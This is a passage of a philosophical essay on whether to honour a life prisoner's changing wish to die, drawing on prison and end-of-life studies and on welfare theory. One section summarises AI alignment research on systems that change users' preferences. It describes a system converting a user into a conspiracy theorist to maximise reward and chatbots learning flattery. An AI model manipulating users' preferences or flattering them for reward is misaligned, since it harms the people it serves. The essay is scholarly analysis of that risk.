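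A court that can't tell what a prisoner wants still has to decide what to do, including where to hold him in the meantime. The least disputable course is to start with what all the evidence supports, which in his case means moving him out of solitary and asking him again. Someone who has steadily wanted to die for years could reasonably object that this only prolongs his imprisonment, but the objection is weaker for a man who changed his mind twice in eight months.

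People also disagree about whether the person should be able to *reject the result*. Yudkowsky gives Fred the final say over other humans, but not always over a machine that can predict a disaster. Courts already deny the final say to prisoners they find incompetent. It is easier to defend a weaker condition, that nobody may obtain the person's agreement by changing the person.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a procedure should filter out bad wants. Harsanyi excludes malice, and Dai fears what would happen if people's worst standards shaped the result. Armstrong accepts that an accurate account of an evil person's preferences will be evil. Armstrong seems right if the purpose is to find out what the citizen wants, because a procedure that quietly removed her wish for revenge would misreport her preferences. The government could still refuse to act on that wish, but it would have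 to give its own reasons and could not claim that she had never really wanted revenge.

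## Preferences that change, and whether satisfying them makes a life better

Suppose a court could read a prisoner's current preferences perfectly. In year 1 of his sentence, he would rather die than go on living in prison. In year 15, he would rather live. Both readings are correct, so a better method wouldn't help the court decide which one to follow. The court would also have to ask whether following either would do him any good, because people can want things that make their lives worse.

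### The first years of a life sentence

Crewe, Hulley and Wright, in *Swimming with the Tide*, interviewed 146 people in England and Wales who were serving life sentences for murder. All had been sentenced by the age of 25 and had to serve at least 15 years before they could be released. Those in their first four years described bewilderment, anger and a kind of vertigo at the time ahead. Most of those further into their sentences said they had come to accept them, usually after several years, and now thought of prison as the place where their life was happening.

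Jackie, one of the women, told a member of staff before her conviction that she would kill herself if she got a life sentence. Once convicted, she found a strength she hadn't known she had. Four years into a minimum term of 22 years, she copes by never thinking about the sentence as a whole, because doing so brings on suicidal thoughts. Her prediction was wrong, but a procedure that made her contemplate all 22 years before answering, as theories of informed preference seem to require, might well lead her to give the same answer again.

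Hulley, Crewe and Wright, in *Re-examining the problems of long-term imprisonment*, surveyed 294 men who met the same criteria. The men rated from 1 to 5 how often each of 39 problems arose and how hard it was to deal with, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to score its severity. For deprivations such as missing somebody or missing a social life, the average score was 14.2 among men in the first sixth of their minimum term and 7.9 among men who had passed the end of it. Feeling suicidal was the least severe of the 39 problems.

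A man's score can fall even if he wants the same things as before. If he misses his daughter as often as ever, at 5, but the difficulty of coping falls from 4 to 2, his score drops from 20 (5 × 4) to 10 (5 × 2). His life has probably become more bearable.

The survey also compared different men at different stages and didn't follow the same men over time. Only 20 had passed their minimum term, and they had generally received shorter terms than the newcomers. Neither study could easily reach the people who coped worst. Crewe and colleagues learned that 191 people who met their criteria had gone to secure psychiatric hospitals during their sentences. (For scale, 818 people in the prison system met the criteria when the fieldwork began.)

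Both studies left out prisoners who could never be released, whose situation is closest to life without parole. Hulley and colleagues describe an American survey of 18 men who had served between 20 and 37 years of such sentences. Feeling suicidal came last in that survey too. This is some evidence that people can adapt without hope of release, though it comes only from men who had survived at least 20 years. Jarman's *Life imprisonment in mature adulthood* suggests that men who start a life sentence later in life adapt more quickly than those sentenced young.

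Medical researchers have repeatedly asked the same patients which treatments they would want near the end of life. Catherine Auriemma and colleagues reviewed this work in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014). In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Wishes to refuse treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it. But Peter Ditto and colleagues found in *Context Changes Choices* (2006) that older people wanted less life-sustaining treatment shortly after a hospital stay than before it, though their wishes had largely returned to the earlier level some months later.

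Refusing a ventilator is different from asking for an execution, but these studies suggest that a prisoner's wish to die may either last or pass. Asking only during the worst weeks therefore isn't enough to settle what the prisoner wants.

### The same man in year 1 and year 15

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on whose view counts. Suppose a prisoner will live another 40 years if the state doesn't execute him. For the first 14 years he rates every year of prison life, including the later ones, at −4, where death is 0. From year 15 onwards he rates every year at 3. The table shows what four rules would recommend if he asked for execution in year 1.

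| Whose rating counts | Value of living on | Verdict in year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 40 × (−4) = −160 | Execution |
| Later self | 40 × 3 = 120 | Life |
| All selves, weighted by time | 14 × (−4) + 26 × 3 = 22 | Life |
| Only changes that every self accepts | −160 for one self, 120 for the other | Whatever would have happened anyway |

The prisoner's present self already knows that he will adapt to prison life, and he still rates those later years at −4. He may be horrified at the thought of becoming someone who is content in a cell. If he had failed to foresee that he would adapt, as Jackie did, telling him about other prisoners might change his mind and remove the conflict.

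The result of weighting by time is fragile, even though the method looks like a fair compromise. If the prisoner dies of natural causes at the end of year 25, the later self has only 11 years, and the total falls from 22 to −23. If we instead halve the later self's ratings, the total falls to −17. The prisoner's behavior doesn't show that a rating of 3 in year 15 is on the same scale as a rating of −4 in year 1, just as how often someone chooses something doesn't show how much they care about it.

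The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends a more flexible form of weighting in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's decision somewhat like a group decision and recommends using a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. The weights needn't depend on distance in time, so a self who shares more of the present self's character and memories might count for more. That seems reasonable, but in this example halving the weight of the later self would reverse the verdict, and the prisoner in year 15 would surely object to having counted for half as much. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects to the whole approach because it treats a person as a collection of moments and neglects the practical unity of a life. A prisoner planning for his old age usually acts for himself rather than on behalf of someone else.

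Requiring every self to accept a change avoids choosing how much weight each self gets, but someone still has to decide what counts as a change. If the prisoner's appeals would otherwise continue, his later self can veto the execution. If the execution would otherwise go ahead and a governor offers to commute the sentence, his present self can veto the commutation.

An execution also removes the later self whose view would have counted. Suppose we count only the selves who will actually exist. If the state executes him in year 1, the only self who ever exists approves of it. If the state lets him live, the weighted total of 22 is in favor of letting him live. Whichever decision the state makes passes the test, so the test can't guide the decision. To avoid this, a rule must count a self whom the decision may prevent from existing.

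This supports delay, since a living prisoner can ask for death later, as volunteers who resumed their appeals still could. But by the prisoner's own reckoning at the time, the first 14 years are worth −56 to him, and he has to live through them for the sake of a future self whose attitude he rejects.

### AI systems that change the people they serve

Much of the research on AI alignment leaves this problem out. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) classified 94 papers published up to 2024 and judged that 53% treat human values as static. That figure is rough, because the researchers agreed only about half the time when they rated papers independently on this question.

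Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, tackle it directly. In the usual model, a person has one reward function. In theirs, the reward function $R_\theta$ depends on the person's state of mind $\theta$, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action by the AI system can change both the world and $\theta$. Adding up the rewards over time,

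$$\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

now requires a decision about which $\theta$ should evaluate each step, where $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$ and $a_t$ is what the system does.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first showing and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later showing 100. If each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at the time, the total returns to zero after the second showing and reaches 100 after the third. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. It can do so without any intention to harm him, because converting him earns the most reward.

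Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The current self at each step | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The last self, looking back | Permits any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial reward | The first self | Can lock in early wants or make later selves miserable |
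| Natural shifts | The selves the person would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people develop better wants than they would have anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current self, but the system may not alter how the person develops | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current self, one step at a time | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
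| Privileged reward | One self chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose that self |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Serving the initial self's preferences can harm a person, even though the system gains nothing by changing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, changing his preferences as a side effect and making him miserable.

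Final reward is close to how developers train many chatbots, because annotators judge a response after they have read it. If flattery or a confident tone wins them over, the system learns to use it. A chatbot that counselled our prisoner might encourage his despair if developers fitted it to his wishes in year 1. If they instead trained it to maximise his eventual satisfaction, it might use any available means to make him content with his cell.

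Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is the strictest. It requires a course of action to be at least as good as inaction according to every self the person could become. Among the courses that pass, the system picks one for which no alternative would be better for one self without being worse for another. The rule counts selves who could exist even if they never do, so the preferences of the prisoner's later self still count if he is executed. But the rule also lets some strange selves block actions. With enough persuasion, the prisoner might become a man who adores captivity or one who despises all life, and very few actions would satisfy both.

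The rule also assumes that inaction is well defined. That assumption makes sense for an AI assistant that its user can switch off, but a court has no comparable option. If the court refuses the prisoner's request, the state keeps holding him in conditions the state chose.

All of these faults come from small invented examples, which prove that an objective can fail but not how often it will, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that people help friends whose wants are changing, though they have no theory of how to do it, so an acceptable compromise may be possible even if an ideal one isn't. More worryingly, the problem remains even though they assume the designer knows every reward function exactly. They also show that changing the story about Bob without changing the numbers can make the same influence look desirable, so whether an influence is legitimate depends on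 facts that the reward functions leave out.

### Wanting what is available

The prisoner's contentment in year 15 may look like one of those illegitimate changes. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain *adaptive preferences*, which people form by unknowingly playing down what they can't have. He thought deliberately training oneself to want what is within reach was different, and compatible with being free.

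The interviews in Crewe and colleagues contain signs of both. Bernard, who had served 24 years, organised his year around the gym, putting on bulk in winter and losing it in summer. That looks like a deliberate way of making prison time his own. Carl, one year into his sentence, said he really missed only women and seeing his family when he wanted, and would otherwise be living much the same life outside. The researchers read remarks like his as playing down what prison takes away.

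If Carl later says that he doesn't mind being locked up, that is not a reason to keep him there, because release was not an option for him and he might change his mind as soon as it became one. His preference for living over dying is harder to dismiss. Elster thought that a want can't be explained by a lack of alternatives if the person was free to act otherwise, and a prisoner on death row who can drop his appeals has an alternative to living.

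Early despair is also a response to circumstances, since a man who has just lost his family, his home and his future may want to die because of where he is. If circumstances make the later preference suspect, they make the earlier one suspect too, so adaptation alone doesn't favour either preference. Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that an adaptive preference can deserve respect if the person would endorse it on reflection. By that standard, Bernard's wish to live could count for as much as anyone's. But he would also have to do that reflecting in prison, where the same pressures may shape it.

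### Whether satisfaction is welfare

On one theory, a person's life goes better the more they get what they prefer. The theory is attractive because, under it, officials don't decide what is good for other people. It also makes the two-selves problem urgent, since only the two rankings could show whether living on is good for the prisoner.

Taken literally, the theory counts too many satisfied preferences as benefits. A woman might want a particular murderer executed, move abroad and never learn that the execution took place. Her preference is satisfied, but it is hard to see how her life has improved. Parfit made a similar point about wishing a stranger well and never hearing that the stranger recovered. A defender can restrict the theory to preferences about one's own life, but then it would exclude most of what voters want from the death penalty.

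One way to satisfy people's preferences is to change them, which is a problem for the view that satisfaction is all that matters. A prison governor could satisfy a prisoner who wants to be free by releasing him or by persuading him to want his cell. On this view, both are equally good for the prisoner if they leave him equally satisfied. Most people would think he is better off released, though they could accept that persuasion would do him some good, because being less unhappy is worth something.

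Daniel Hausman rejects the theory that well-being consists in satisfying preferences. He and Michael McPherson argue in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009) that preferences are only evidence about what is good for people. The evidence is good when people have their own interests in mind and judge them well. A defendant who accepts a plea bargain after weeks of legal advice may meet both conditions. A prisoner who drops his appeals to spare the victim's family doesn't meet the first.

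Hausman's view changes the problem of the two selves. A court no longer has to decide which self has authority. It can ask which one is better placed to judge. The prisoner in year 15 has lived through the early years and knows what the later ones are like, whereas the prisoner in year 1 is guessing, and Jackie's case shows how badly such guesses can go. That favours the later self. But the men still in prison in year 15 exclude those who killed themselves, and a man who has endured so much has a motive to believe it was worth it. (In year 1, of course, the court can't question the later self at all, and would have to rely on what other long-serving prisoners say.)

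Critics can reply that we can't judge how good the evidence is without some idea of what welfare is. That is true, but a rough idea is often enough. We don't need a complete theory of welfare to know that chronic pain and isolation are bad for people.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) makes three objections to having AI systems follow revealed preferences. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or a wish to hurt themselves. They also have preferences, some of them malicious, about how others should live. Finally, they adapt to deprivation, so people who have had little may not ask for much. Gabriel adds that supplying information and correcting faulty reasoning wouldn't remove the first two problems, because a well-informed person can still want to harm themselves or somebody else.

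Gabriel considers aiming at well-being directly, by promoting goods such as health, relationships, autonomy and self-worth. He thinks people disagree relatively little about these. That seems right for most everyday decisions, but people who accept the whole list can still disagree about which goods matter more in our prisoner's case. Keeping him alive preserves his health and perhaps his relationships, but refusing his request overrides his autonomy. Gabriel doesn't think well-being is the whole answer either, because we can know what is good for someone without knowing what others may do to bring it about. He prefers principles that leave people some control over their own lives within moral limits.

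### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Carroll co-wrote, takes a similar step. It accepts that informed preferences can handle changes that come from learning. They don't help when someone's values change through drift, choice or a new way of life, because the later values needn't be better informed than the earlier ones. The paper therefore proposes that an AI system should meet the standards of its role and use a person's preferences as information about how to do so.

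A general assistant's role would include admitting uncertainty about what the person wants, leaving hard choices to them, letting their values develop without manipulating them, and refusing to help harm others. The paper argues that developers already do something like this, though perhaps without describing it that way. When annotators judge whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or harmless, they mostly apply a standard rather than report what they want for themselves.

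Recent work supports the complaint that the field treats preferences and values as the same thing. Smart and colleagues judged that 82% of the 94 papers they reviewed use preferences as a stand-in for values, and that 79% never define or describe values. Their sample somewhat exaggerates the pattern, because they chose from papers that cite four well-known works on training with human feedback, where preferences are the usual data. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, suggests attaching people's reasons to their preferences and building systems for particular settings, while accepting that such systems won't suit every situation. Li also warns that asking communities to work out their own standards favours those with the time and institutions to do it.

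The law already has roles of this kind. A prisoner's lawyer can tell him how others have adapted, try to get him moved out of solitary and argue with him for months, without claiming to know which of his selves is the real one. A judge may then refuse a request that the lawyer was right to file. Dividing the work between them can protect the prisoner from any one person's theory of what he wants.

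But someone still has to write the standards. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that the people affected negotiate them, which brings back disputes about whose views count and how to weigh them. The standards may also not settle the hardest cases. Two conscientious lawyers who agree that they should respect a client's values and protect him from a terrible mistake can still disagree about whether to help him die.
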